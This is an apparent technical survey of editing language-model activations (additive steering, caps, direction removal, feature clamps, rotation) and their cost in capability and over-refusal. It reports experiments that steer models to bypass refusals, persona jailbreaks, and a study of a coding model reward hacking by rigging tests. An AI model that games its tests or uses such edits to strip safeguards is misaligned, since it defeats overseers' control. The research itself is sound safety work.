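# What Hard Limits on a Language Model's Internal Activations Cost in Capability, Calibration and Over-Refusal

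## What it means to limit an activation inside a language model

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, transforms those lists many times, and converts the last ones into a prediction of what comes next. Researchers call the intermediate lists activations. They can read an activation while the model runs, and they can also overwrite it, which changes what the model writes. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research into the internal workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe such edits as a lightweight way to control a model, because they don't require retraining it or changing its weights (the numbers that training produced, which stay the same for every input).

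Limiting an activation means preventing some quantity computed from it from rising above or falling below a threshold, or holding that quantity at a particular value. Other edits shift the activation by a fixed amount. Developers usually impose limits for safety, to block a pattern in the activations that goes with harmful answers. But the few thousand numbers in an activation also encode everything else the model has computed about the text so far, so a limit aimed at one behaviour can damage others.

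Harmlessness is the degree to which a model avoids producing content or taking actions that would hurt someone. Helpfulness is how well it does what its user legitimately wants. Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a test question, "How can I kill a Python process?", in which "kill" means stopping a running program. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct.

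### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each one. Every vector has the same number of entries, which is 3,072 in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two modules. The attention module moves information between token positions, so the vector for "it" can take in information from the vector for the noun it refers to. The second module, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on each position separately, and much of the model's factual recall seems to happen there.

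Neither module replaces the vector it works on. Each computes an update and adds it. Write h₀ for a token's starting vector; after layer n its vector is

hₙ = h₀ + (the sum of everything the attention and MLP modules of layers 1 to n have added).

This running total is the residual stream, which Barez and colleagues describe as the shared channel through which the parts of the model exchange information. An edit at one layer becomes part of the total, so every later layer reads the edited version, and attention can carry the effect to later tokens. But later layers also add their own updates. A limit at layer 20 is guaranteed to hold only at that layer, because the update at layer 21 may put back what the edit took out. A full description of an edit therefore has to name the layers and token positions where it applies, as well as the formula.

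In the usual modern design, each module reads a normalised copy of the residual stream. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) notes that layer normalisation, the traditional method, has mostly given way to a simpler one, RMSNorm. RMSNorm divides a token's vector by the root mean square of its entries, then multiplies each entry by a learned constant. Making the incoming vector ten times as long would leave the output practically unchanged, so a module responds to the vector's direction and hardly at all to its length.

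Length still matters in one respect, because a module's update turns a short vector further than a long one. Vectors tend to grow longer because the residual stream is a sum that keeps gaining terms, which *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) gives as the reason models need normalisation. Some designers restrain this growth directly. The model in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) normalises each module's output as well as its input, and rescales the stream according to how many updates it has accumulated. The same length can therefore be ordinary in one layer or model and extreme in another. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports that, in seven models from four families, vectors within a single layer have nearly the same length, so tokens differ mostly in direction.

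### How researchers find a direction

Most edits assume that a concept or behaviour corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, an idea called the linear representation hypothesis. Let v be a vector of length 1 that points in this direction. The projection of an activation h onto v is p = v·h, the sum of the products of their matching entries. It measures how much of the direction the activation contains. The activation can then be written as h = p v + r, where r is the remainder at right angles to v. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as an approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others. This seems right, because models are known to spread some concepts over a curved surface or over several interacting directions.

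The most common way to find v needs no training. A researcher collects two sets of examples that differ in the behaviour of interest, records the activations at one layer, averages each set, and subtracts one average from the other. For example, if activations had only two entries, and the average was (4, 1) over harmful requests and (1, −3) over harmless ones, the difference would be (3, 4). Dividing by its length, 5, gives v = (0.6, 0.8). The harmful average then has a projection of 3.2 and the harmless average −1.8, a difference of 5.

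*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) uses this method to study how chat models decline requests. It notes that the direction of the difference shows how the two sets differ, and its length shows by how much. Scaling v to length 1 discards the original length, but that length is still useful for choosing the strength of an edit. In the example, a shift of −5 along v would move the average harmful request to the average harmless request's position along that direction.

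An activation exists for every layer and every token, and the recipe doesn't specify which ones to use. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* computes a candidate vector for each combination of layer and token position after the user's instruction. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) uses 450 harmful and 450 harmless prompts, takes the activation at the last token of each, and repeats the calculation at three depths.

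When computing a direction, the choice of examples matters more than the arithmetic. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) wanted a direction for reward hacking, which in their case meant a coding model rigging its solution to pass a faulty test. They averaged the activations over passages in which the model turned to cheating and subtracted the average over the rest of its reasoning in the same transcript. They did the same for passages in which the model declined to cheat, scaled both results to length 1, and took the difference. Comparing passages within a transcript should cancel most of what is specific to a task. But a model that declines to cheat is usually about to submit its work, and the resulting direction pointed partly towards finishing the task as well as towards doing it honestly, so editing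 along it changes both.

### What a sparse autoencoder feature is

Averaging requires a researcher to know in advance which behaviour to look for, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can be trained without labels. An SAE is a second, much smaller network, trained on the language model's activations to break each one into a few recognisable components. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from the AI company Anthropic.

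An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation h into a long list of numbers z₁, z₂, z₃ and so on, nearly all of them zero and none of them negative. Each position in the list is a feature, and its number is the feature's value for that token. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum,

ĥ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …,

where b is a constant vector and each dᵢ is a learned direction belonging to feature i. In the standard form, training minimises the squared distance between h and ĥ plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the feature values. The first term rewards faithful reconstruction and the penalty pushes most values to zero. Researchers usually also fix the length of every dᵢ at 1. Otherwise the network could shrink all its feature values and lengthen the directions to match, which would reduce the penalty and gain nothing.

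The SAE that O'Brien and colleagues trained on Phi-3 Mini has 24,576 features, eight times the 3,072 dimensions of the activation, and uses 32 features for any one token. Training does not label the features, so people or other language models have to inspect the texts on which a feature is active and guess what it represents. Even a good description of when a feature is active may not reliably predict what happens when somebody changes its value.

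A feature's value is related to the activation's projection onto dᵢ but is not the same number, because the encoder has its own weights and sets weak readings to zero. An activation can therefore have a small component along dᵢ even when the feature's value is zero.

### Six edits

In the table, h is the activation, ‖h‖ is its length, v is a direction of length 1 and p is the projection of h onto v. For the feature clamp, z is the feature's value and d is its decoder direction. The developer chooses the numbers s, t, k and c.

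| Edit | What happens to the measured quantity | New activation |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | p becomes p + s | h + s v |
| Ceiling | p becomes min(p, t) | h − max(0, p − t) v |
| Floor | p becomes max(p, t) | h + max(0, t − p) v |
| Direction removal | p becomes 0 | h − p v |
| Feature clamp | z becomes the constant k | h + (k − z) d |
| Norm cap | ‖h‖ becomes min(‖h‖, c) | h × min(1, c/‖h‖) |

Addition, or additive steering, is the oldest and simplest of these. A positive s strengthens the behaviour associated with v, and a negative s weakens it.

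A cap is either a ceiling or a floor. It computes the activation's projection p onto v and, if p is on the wrong side of the threshold t, moves the activation along v until p equals t. Otherwise it leaves the activation unchanged. The formulas require v to have length 1. If v had length 2, subtracting (p − t) v would move the measured projection four times as far as intended. Researchers use the name "activation capping" for both kinds of cap. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) use it for a floor meant to keep a model close to its default assistant character, while Meek and colleagues use it for a ceiling.

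Direction removal subtracts the whole component along v and leaves only the remainder r. To remove several directions at once, the edit subtracts everything in the space they span. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) treats the single direction as the simplest case, and tests directions by both adding and removing them. If adding a direction produces a behaviour, the direction is sufficient for it; if removing the direction stops the behaviour, that is evidence that the direction is necessary. Removal sets the projection to zero, which is not a neutral value. In the example with two-entry activations, the average harmless request had a projection of −1.8, so removal would shift harmless requests too, in the opposite direction from harmful ones.

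To clamp a feature, O'Brien and colleagues encode the activation, overwrite only that feature's value with a constant, and decode the result. Because the decoder is a weighted sum, changing the value from z to k changes the output by exactly (k − z) d. However, the reconstruction is never perfect. If the developer passes the edited reconstruction straight to the next layer, every token also loses whatever the SAE failed to capture, including tokens whose feature already had the value k. The developer can prevent this by computing the reconstruction error h − ĥ before the edit and adding it back afterwards, which gives the formula in the table. O'Brien and colleagues describe this step as optional, but it should be standard, because without it the effect of the clamp is mixed with the effect of the reconstruction error.

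The norm cap shrinks the entire activation when its length exceeds c, without using a particular direction or feature. Engineers have long applied the same rule to gradients, the vectors of adjustments that a network receives during training. *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (2012) rescales any gradient longer than a threshold to the threshold length.

### Four tokens

Suppose four tokens have projections onto v of 2, 4, 5 and 9, and a developer wants to lower the 9 to 6. Three of the edits can do this, and the table compares them with direction removal. The last column sums the squared distances the activations move, a rough measure of how disruptive each edit is.

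| Edit | Projections afterwards | Tokens changed | Total squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 4, 5, 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Ceiling at 6 | 2, 4, 5, 6 | 1 | 9 |
| Adding −3 | −1, 1, 2, 6 | 4 | 36 |
| Holding p at 6 | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 4 | 30 |
| Direction removal | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 4 | 126 |

The row for holding p at 6 also describes a feature clamp, if 2, 4, 5 and 9 are the values of a feature whose decoder direction has length 1 and the developer adds the reconstruction error back. Holding p at 6 moves the token with the value 9, which the clamp was meant to correct, by 3, but it moves the first token, which had the least to do with the behaviour, by 4. A higher constant makes the changes more uneven. A clamp at 10 would move a token with a value of 9 by 1, and a token where the feature was absent by 10.

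The norm cap also depends on the rest of the activation. Suppose the fourth token's remainder r has length 12. The whole activation then has length 15, since 9² + 12² = 15². A norm cap at 10 multiplies the whole vector by 10/15. The projection drops from 9 to 6, as with the ceiling, but the remainder also shrinks, from 12 to 8.

With the direction v = (0.6, 0.8) from earlier, the activation (15, 0) has exactly these measurements. The ceiling at 6 moves it 3 units to (13.2, −2.4), which changes its direction. The norm cap moves it 5 units to (10, 0) without changing its direction. The next module's input is a normalised copy, so the norm cap leaves that input practically unchanged. But the module's own update then has more relative weight, because it is added to a shorter vector. Two edits that produce the same projection, here 6, can therefore have quite different effects.

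### Hard or soft, conditional or unconditional

A model can use a projection only to the extent that it varies. If p is larger for a request to build a weapon than for a question about kitchen knives, a later layer can use p to tell the two apart. Whether it still can after an edit depends on how the edit changes the gaps between tokens. Addition leaves every gap unchanged, including the gap of 4 between the third and fourth tokens in the example. The ceiling reduces that gap to 1. It preserves differences among tokens below the threshold and erases differences among tokens above it, so two tokens at 7 and 9 would both end up at 6. Removal and clamping reduce every gap to zero, so a later layer that relied on p receives the same value at every token.

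Erasing information at one place in a model may not erase it from the whole model. Barez and colleagues caution that a direction which controls refusal may be only one of several structures that represent it, and information about the request may survive in r, in other layers or at other token positions. The model may therefore keep an ability that the edit seemed to destroy, or a behaviour that the edit should have stopped.

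An edit is hard if it guarantees a value or a bound for every input, at least at the layer where it acts. Caps, direction removal, feature clamps and norm caps are all hard. Addition is soft because it shifts a token's projection without bounding it. Adding −3 lowers a projection of 9 to 6, but it lowers a projection of 30 only to 27. This difference could matter a great deal against an attacker who looks for inputs with extreme activations.

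Whether an edit is conditional is easily confused with whether it is hard. A conditional edit applies a test and leaves the activation unchanged if the test fails. Caps are hard and conditional, while a feature clamp in its plain form is hard and unconditional. Addition is soft and unconditional, since every token receives the same push whether or not the behaviour is present. Edits can also be soft and conditional. *GAPS* (2026), which proposes its own selective method, describes earlier systems that add a steering vector only when the current activation aligns with a second direction representing the condition, or that scale the push by the output of a trained detector. So when a hard edit does more damage than a soft one, the reason may be that it changed far more tokens rather than that it was hard.

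Direction removal is unconditional by the definition because it applies no test, but the size of the change equals the size of the projection, so a token with p = 0 is unchanged. Meek and colleagues call edits of this type self-gating. Clamping a feature to zero behaves similarly, provided the developer adds the reconstruction error back. Clamping the same feature to a high value instead changes tokens most when the feature is inactive.

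Meek and colleagues give three reasons to expect less harm from a cap than from addition. A cap makes smaller changes, changes fewer tokens, and confines the activations to a narrower range, which leaves a developer with less to check. In the four-token example, the cap does make smaller changes to fewer tokens, with a total of 9 against 36 for addition, but this is because its ceiling is above three of the four projections. A ceiling of 1 would change all four tokens, for a total of 90, and a ceiling of 0 would be identical to direction removal for these tokens. In practice, how many tokens a cap changes depends on where its ceiling falls among the projections of ordinary text. A ceiling at the 99th percentile changes one ordinary token in a hundred, while a ceiling at the 25th percentile changes three out of four.

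## Why a change along one direction disturbs others

An edit that moves an activation only along v, and by exactly the intended amount, can still change behaviours that seem to have nothing to do with v. The usual explanation is geometric, and it rests on four premises:

1. A model represents each concept as a direction, and an activation's projection onto that direction measures how strongly the concept is present.
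2. Many of these directions are not at right angles to one another.
3. Moving an activation along one direction therefore changes its projections onto others.
4. Later layers use those projections, so changing them changes what the model writes.

Some overlap is unavoidable if a model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions. A space with 3,072 dimensions can hold at most 3,072 directions at right angles to one another, and the sparse autoencoder that O'Brien and colleagues trained on activations of that size has 24,576 features. But the overlap could be slight. The cosine between two directions of length 1 is their dot product, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. Two random directions in 3,072 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 (one divided by the square root of 3,072), so a shift of 3 along one would change the projection onto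 the other by only about 0.05. Overlap can therefore explain serious damage only if some directions lie much closer together than random ones.

If an edit moves an activation from h to x, the activation's projection onto another direction f changes by f·(x − h). Addition, caps and direction removal all move the activation some distance s along the edited direction v, so the projection onto f changes by s times the cosine between f and v. These edits differ only in s. A feature clamp works the same way, with the feature's decoder direction in place of v. The norm cap instead shrinks every projection by the same proportion.

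### A formula for collateral damage

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, turn this argument into a measurement. They define collateral damage as the expected squared change in projection over all the features an edit was not aimed at:

damage = E[(f·(x − h))²] = (x − h)ᵀ S (x − h), where S = E[f fᵀ].

E means the average over non-target features f. S is a square table of numbers with one row and one column per dimension of the activation. It shows which directions many of these features share, and so where moving the activation would disturb them most.

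Suppose there are only two other features, whose cosines with v are 0.6 and 0. A shift of −3 along v changes the projections onto them by −1.8 and 0. The damage is the mean of the squared changes, 3.24 and 0, which is 1.62. To check this with the formula, let v = (1, 0) and let the features be (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1). Then S has the rows (0.18, 0.24) and (0.24, 0.82), and the formula gives (−3)² × 0.18 = 1.62.

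In this example, the damage from any edit that moves only along v is 0.18 s², so doubling the shift quadruples the damage. S also doesn't affect which of these edits does the least damage along a given v, so the formula ranks the edits in the earlier four-token example exactly as their total squared changes did.

S starts to matter when the edit may also move the activation perpendicular to v. Suppose the edit moves the activation by (−3, 0.88) instead of (−3, 0). The projection onto v still falls by 3, but the two features now change by about −1.1 and 0.88. The new edit disturbs a feature that the plain shift did not affect, but it disturbs the other one less, and the damage drops from 1.62 to 0.99.

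In practice nobody has a list of a model's features, so S has to be estimated. One option is to use an SAE's decoder directions, weighted by how strongly each feature is active in ordinary text. Nguyen and colleagues reject this because it requires a good SAE for every layer and ignores features that tend to be active together. They instead take 100,000 token activations from C4, a large collection of web text, scale each to length 1, and average h hᵀ over them. This takes little compute, but the formula then penalizes disturbing a direction because ordinary activations lie along it, whether or not it matters to the model's answers. A feature that is active mainly on dangerous requests contributes almost nothing to an average over web text, so an edit could damage it badly and incur little penalty. The method allows a developer to use different text, which seems wise for a safety edit.

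### Rotating an activation instead of shifting it

A shift along v can disturb even a feature at right angles to v, because it changes the length by which the model divides the activation when normalising it. In the earlier example, the activation has a length of 15, with a projection of 9 and a remainder of 12. A ceiling of 6 on the projection reduces the length to about 13.4, so after normalisation everything in the remainder is about 12% stronger than it would have been without the edit.

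Some methods avoid changing the length by rotating the activation. Spherical interpolation, or Slerp, turns h towards or away from v, within the plane that contains both, until it reaches a chosen alignment. If h has length 1 and a is the target cosine with v, the result is

x = a v + √(1 − a²) × r/‖r‖,

where r is the remainder of h at right angles to v. With the activation of length 15, lowering the projection from 9 to 6 in this way raises the remainder from 12 to about 13.7. Rotation keeps the length constant, but it can't lower one component without raising the rest.

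Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, point out that familiar edits are special cases of rotation once the length is fixed. Addition turns the activation by less than 180 degrees, and direction removal turns it until it is at 90 degrees to v. Their own method rotates within one fixed plane for the whole model. The plane contains v and a second axis, which captures most of the variation among the directions they computed at different layers. If q is the part of h that lies in this plane, and b₁ and b₂ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span it, then

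x = h − q + ‖q‖ (cos θ b₁ + sin θ b₂).

The edit rotates q to the angle θ and leaves everything outside the plane unchanged. The argument for its safety is that other features are nearly at right angles to the plane, so they hardly change. An adaptive version is conditional: it rotates a token's activation only when the activation's projection onto v is positive.

The experiments only partly support this. Vu and Nguyen applied the adaptive version to models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, in 10-degree steps around the circle. Scores on small versions of standard benchmarks mostly held up, except for Qwen2.5-3B, whose scores fell between 160 and 280 degrees. Vu and Nguyen attribute the drop to other features lying in the same plane, and they expect such overlap to be more common in small models. The unconditional version was much worse for the 3-billion-parameter models, which produced incoherent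 text over a wide range of angles.

In *Selective Steering*, Dang and Ngo (2026) ran a similar comparison on Qwen2.5-3B with 100 school mathematics problems, using the angle that best overcame refusals for each method. The model solved 88% without steering, 0% with unconditional rotation, 85% with the adaptive version, and 88% when they rotated only at layers where harmful and harmless requests had average projections of opposite sign. Angles and planes differed somewhat between methods, so the comparison isn't fully controlled, but it suggests that the number of tokens and layers an edit changes can matter at least as much as how v overlaps with other directions.

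### COAST

Nguyen and colleagues' method, COAST, combines rotation with their damage formula. It looks for the least damaging edited activation that keeps the original length and has a chosen alignment with v.

Activations of length 1 can be pictured as points on a globe with v at the north pole. Fixing the alignment with v confines the edited activation to one circle of latitude. Spherical interpolation follows the meridian to that circle. COAST starts where spherical interpolation ends and moves along the circle towards lower damage. At each step it computes the direction in which damage rises fastest, 2S(x − h), discards any part that would change the length or the alignment, and moves opposite to what remains. Nguyen and colleagues prove that an idealised version with infinitely small steps reaches the point of lowest damage, but they take only one step in their experiments.

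If edits of equal length are penalised equally in every direction, the shortest edit is best, and COAST reduces to spherical interpolation. This happens when features are spread evenly in all directions. It also happens when a developer wants to limit the worst possible change to any feature at right angles to v, or to any feature whose cosine with v stays below some small bound. The bound makes no difference because the target alignment already fixes the change along v, so only the perpendicular part is left to minimise. S would therefore be of no use if features were nearly at right angles to v and the developer cared about the worst case.

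Nguyen and colleagues tested COAST by steering four models to answer harmful requests that they would normally refuse. Attack success is the share of those requests that got a harmful answer, and accuracy is the average score on six benchmarks of 100 questions each. In Gemma-2-9B, plain addition had lowered performance by 10–20% by the time attack success reached 30–40%. Angular Steering preserved performance, but its attack success stayed below 10%. Dang and Ngo report 67% attack success for the adaptive version on the same model, so such results depend heavily on the set-up. COAST's accuracy was up to 20% higher than addition's at the same attack success.

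They also checked whether the damage formula predicts lost accuracy. On Qwen2.5-14B, the correlation between damage and accuracy was below −0.9 on all six benchmarks. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the plotted points are plain addition and COAST at a range of strengths. Stronger steering increases the damage by definition, and it usually lowers accuracy whatever the reason. The distance an edit moves the activation, which doesn't involve S, might correlate with accuracy just as well. A better test would hold the strength constant and vary only the damage.

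The comparison between COAST and spherical interpolation comes close to that test, because both methods use the same alignment targets and only COAST uses S. The figures are percentages averaged over steering strengths.

| Model | Attack success, Slerp | Attack success, COAST | Accuracy, Slerp | Accuracy, COAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.28 | 19.48 | 71.88 | 72.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.67 | 52.13 | 65.95 | 65.70 |
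| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.68 | 54.76 | 60.10 | 60.43 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.64 | 6.93 | 71.41 | 71.39 |

COAST is ahead on accuracy in two models and behind in two, never by more than about a third of a percentage point, so S has added very little so far. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that COAST falls behind when the step is too large, and running the search to the end might help.

Most of the advantage over plain addition must therefore come from what COAST and spherical interpolation share. Both keep the activation's length fixed and set a separate target for each token by multiplying the chosen alignment by the size of the token's existing alignment with v. So a token with almost no component along v hardly moves, whereas plain addition moves it as far as any other token. The experiments don't separate the effect of fixing the length from the effect of barely moving such tokens.

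### Side effects across 67 behaviours

Benchmarks measure damage in aggregate, but Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured it one behaviour at a time, which allows a more direct test of the premises. They listed 67 behaviours, such as empathy, asking for clarification and strictness in refusing, and computed a direction for each from about 50 pairs of prompts. They added each direction at one middle layer of Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B, at five strengths mild enough to keep the text fluent. Another language model then scored about 128,000 answers from each model on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. Between 47 and 52 of the directions reliably changed their intended behaviour, and the analysis of side effects uses those.

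Between 33% and 50% of the pairs tested showed a statistically significant side effect, with a median size of 0.20 to 0.25 points. The largest was in Gemma-3-4B, where steering towards clear explanations of policy raised the score for taking initiative by 1.09 points. Steering along random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. This control experiment was small, but its result is what one would expect if random directions are nearly perpendicular to those the model uses. Moving an activation is disruptive mainly when it moves along a direction the model uses.

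A single pattern, from elaborate to terse answers, also accounted for about 64% of the variance in side effects in all three models. Steering towards many different behaviours made the model either explain more and give more examples, or do less of both. This fits the idea that directions for different behaviours share components. However, about half of the significant effects remained largely intact after Ong and colleagues removed this pattern, and in the two Gemma models the pattern accounted for less than half of the effect on the core safety behaviours.

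The geometric argument is much less successful at predicting which behaviours will affect which. The cosine between two steering directions explained at most 19% of the variance in side effects for behaviours left out of the fit, and only 1% in Gemma-3-12B. The best variant, which first rescales the space so that ordinary activations vary about equally in every direction, explained 23%, but the same rescaling made predictions worse in Qwen2.5-7B. Measurement noise can't account for these low figures, since separate halves of the prompts gave similar side effects. A direction's cosine with the refusal direction also didn't predict its effect on refusals, so a low cosine is not evidence that an edit will leave refusals unchanged.

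Ordinary cosine may be the wrong measure of closeness. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Information Geometry of Softmax* that where activations directly define a model's output probabilities, a step is naturally measured by how much it changes those probabilities. Two directions can be close by one measure and distant by the other. They derive a steering method from this and prove that it changes a target concept while changing others as little as possible. Their result doesn't directly cover an edit in a middle layer, because the edit's effects still have to pass through many more layers.

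Ong and colleagues also found that the effects of steering can be asymmetric. Among pairs of behaviours where each significantly affected the other, 18–26% had effects of opposite sign. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Any distance between two directions is the same in either order, as is their cosine, so neither can predict effects of opposite sign.

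### Reading and writing along different directions

This asymmetry refutes only one part of the geometric argument, the assumption that the same direction serves both to produce a behaviour and to detect it. Suppose that adding v₁ = (1, 0) produces behaviour 1 and adding v₂ = (0, 1) produces behaviour 2, but that later layers detect behaviour 1 along (1, −0.5) and behaviour 2 along (0.5, 1). Adding v₁ then raises the reading for behaviour 2 by 0.5, while adding v₂ lowers the reading for behaviour 1 by 0.5. The cosine between v₁ and v₂ is 0, which would wrongly suggest that neither affects the other behaviour.

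The forecasting method that Ong and colleagues propose makes this separation. It learns two things from between 1,288 and 2,039 ordinary answers per model, with no steering:

- For each behaviour, a probe u, which is a vector whose dot product with an activation four or five layers after the edit estimates the behaviour's score.
- A matrix W, which estimates the activation at that later layer from the activation at the layer of the edit.

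The predicted side effect of adding v is then u·(Wv). The matrix W carries the shift forward through the layers, and the probe u measures how much of the result resembles the other behaviour.

The next table gives the average rank correlation between predicted and measured side effects for steering directions that were new to the method. A value of 1 would mean that the method ranked the side effects perfectly. The table covers only behaviours that the probes could detect reliably.

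| Basis of the forecast | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between steering directions | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Probe, without the matrix | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Probe and matrix | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Probe and the actual shift, measured during steering | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Limit set by measurement noise | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The method predicts side effects better than cosine similarity but remains far below the limit. Replacing the matrix's estimate with the actual shift barely helps, so most of the error must come from the probes. When Ong and colleagues refitted the probes to side effects measured while steering other behaviours, the correlation rose to between 0.65 and 0.70. A fixed direction for each behaviour can therefore predict side effects fairly well, but training a probe on ordinary text doesn't find that direction.

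The method's advantage over cosine is less clear for predicting the sign of a side effect. Among the 10% of effects it predicted to be largest, the method got the sign right in 68–78% of cases, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common sign. Using cosine gave the right sign in 66–75% of cases, and on matched cases the difference between the two was indistinguishable from zero in every model. The method's main practical advantage may be that it also covers behaviours with no working steering direction.

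The size of a side effect depends more on which behaviour is affected than on which direction caused it. The affected behaviour alone explained 34–49% of the variance in size, while the direction alone explained 5–15%. Some behaviours change easily under almost any steering, and a list of them identified the largest side effects better than the forecast did. Geometry is more useful for ranking directions by their total side effects, which had a correlation of 0.51 to 0.79 with the length of Wv. Part of this correlation arose because the experiment applied the directions at different strengths. After adjustment for strength, the correlation remained in the two larger models but was uncertain in Gemma-3-4B.

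### Erased differences

All of these results come from addition or rotation. Hard limits can also erase differences between tokens, a harm the damage formula doesn't measure. In the four-token example, for any v, the formula gives a lower damage value for holding every projection at 6 than for adding −3, even though only holding erases those differences.

The formula measures how far each token moves separately, so it can't measure lost information, which depends on the tokens taken together. Ong and colleagues couldn't measure this loss either, because they added the same shift at every token, which left the differences between tokens along v intact. For a cap, their method could suggest which other behaviours will change on the tokens that the cap moves, and in which direction. But we can't tell from the angles between directions how many tokens the cap moves, or how much the model relied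 on the differences among them.

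## Caps on how far an activation may go along a direction

Measuring how many tokens a cap affects, and what the model loses as a result, requires running the model with the cap applied. Lu and colleagues did this in January 2026, in the work that introduced activation capping. They wanted to keep chat models in their usual character, because some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get harmful answers out of a model) work by having the model play a villain.

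### The Assistant Axis

A language model first learns to write in many voices. Further training then teaches it to answer as one character, a helpful AI assistant. Lu and colleagues looked for the direction that separates this default character from the others in three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They used another language model to help write 275 roles, such as consultant, bard and ghost, and five system prompts (standing instructions that precede a conversation) for each role. They also wrote 240 questions that different characters would answer differently, which gave 1,200 answers per role (5 × 240). They had a language model judge which answers actually played the role, then averaged the activations over the tokens of those answers to get one vector per role.

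They also collected 1,200 answers from the model behaving normally. The Assistant Axis at a given layer is the average activation over these default answers minus the average of the vectors for fully played roles. This is the usual difference of averages, applied to characters instead of harmful and harmless requests. A high projection onto the axis means the model is close to its default character.

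As a check, they looked for the main way the role vectors differ from one another, without using the default answers. They used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. For the role vectors, this direction, called the first principal component, ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as reviewer and consultant. Its cosine similarity with the Assistant Axis was above 0.71 at the middle layer of all three models.

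A model's position on the axis predicts harmful behaviour moderately well. Lu and colleagues opened 2,750 conversations with the model in various roles and followed each opening with harmful questions. Harmful answers were more common when the opening was further from the Assistant, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. But the angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant, and only the demon gave many harmful answers. The axis measures distance from one character, so a limit on it also restrains harmless characters.

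Models also moved along the axis when nobody was attacking them. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, coding help kept them close to the Assistant, while therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI moved them away from it.

### The floor and its threshold

The cap is the floor defined earlier, applied along the Assistant Axis. Lu and colleagues used it at every token and had to cap several adjacent layers at once to get a useful effect. This fits how the residual stream works, since the update at an uncapped layer can lower the projection again. Capping eight layers in a row doesn't shift the activation eight times as far as capping one would, because after the first capped layer, each edit only has to make up for what the latest layer subtracted.

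They chose the threshold by recording the projections of 912,000 answers, in which the model behaved as the default Assistant or took on various roles and traits, and trying floors at the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. They also varied the depth and number of capped layers. The 25th percentile gave the best trade-off between safety and capability in both models they capped, and it was close to the default Assistant's average projection. They capped layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

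A floor at the 25th percentile is probably much stricter than it sounds, lying above about three-quarters of the calibration answers rather than only the lowest quarter. In a further experiment with the first principal component, Lu and colleagues describe the 1st percentile as a stricter cap than the 25th, which makes sense only if they count percentiles from the Assistant end. If they counted from the other end, the average Assistant answer would fall below most of the others, even though the axis was built so that the Assistant scores higher than the average role.

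The value at the 25th percentile also depends on which answers are in the calibration set. This set has 1,200 answers for each of the 275 roles, so the default Assistant makes up a tiny part of it. A developer who took the 25th percentile of ordinary user conversations would get a different floor for the same model and axis. Reproducing the floor therefore requires the same data as well as the same percentile.

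### Jailbreaks and benchmarks

To test safety, Lu and colleagues used 1,100 jailbreak prompts that assign the model a persona likely to comply and then ask a harmful question. In the three unedited models, these prompts succeeded 65% to 89% of the time. The best caps reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% in relative terms, so roughly a quarter to a third of the prompts would still get a harmful answer.

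The capability tests consisted of 541 problems from IFEval (following explicit instructions), 1,400 from MMLU Pro (general knowledge), 1,000 from GSM8K (school mathematics) and 171 from EQ-Bench (emotional intelligence). The chosen caps left overall performance intact, and some settings slightly raised individual scores.

This is good evidence that a cap can avoid large losses on such tasks, but weaker evidence that it causes no loss at all. Lu and colleagues chose the thresholds and layers using these same benchmarks and jailbreaks, so the chosen setting's results are probably partly due to luck. In a similar exercise with additive steering, *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) selected edits that lowered capability by no more than one percentage point, and only 37.5% of them still met both the behavioural and the capability criteria on held-out data. Lu and colleagues also based their selection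 on the sum of the percentage changes on the four benchmarks, so a gain on one could offset a loss on another. The tests are also fairly small. If a model passes 85% of 541 problems, the standard error of its score is about 1.5 points, so a loss of a point or two would be hard to detect.

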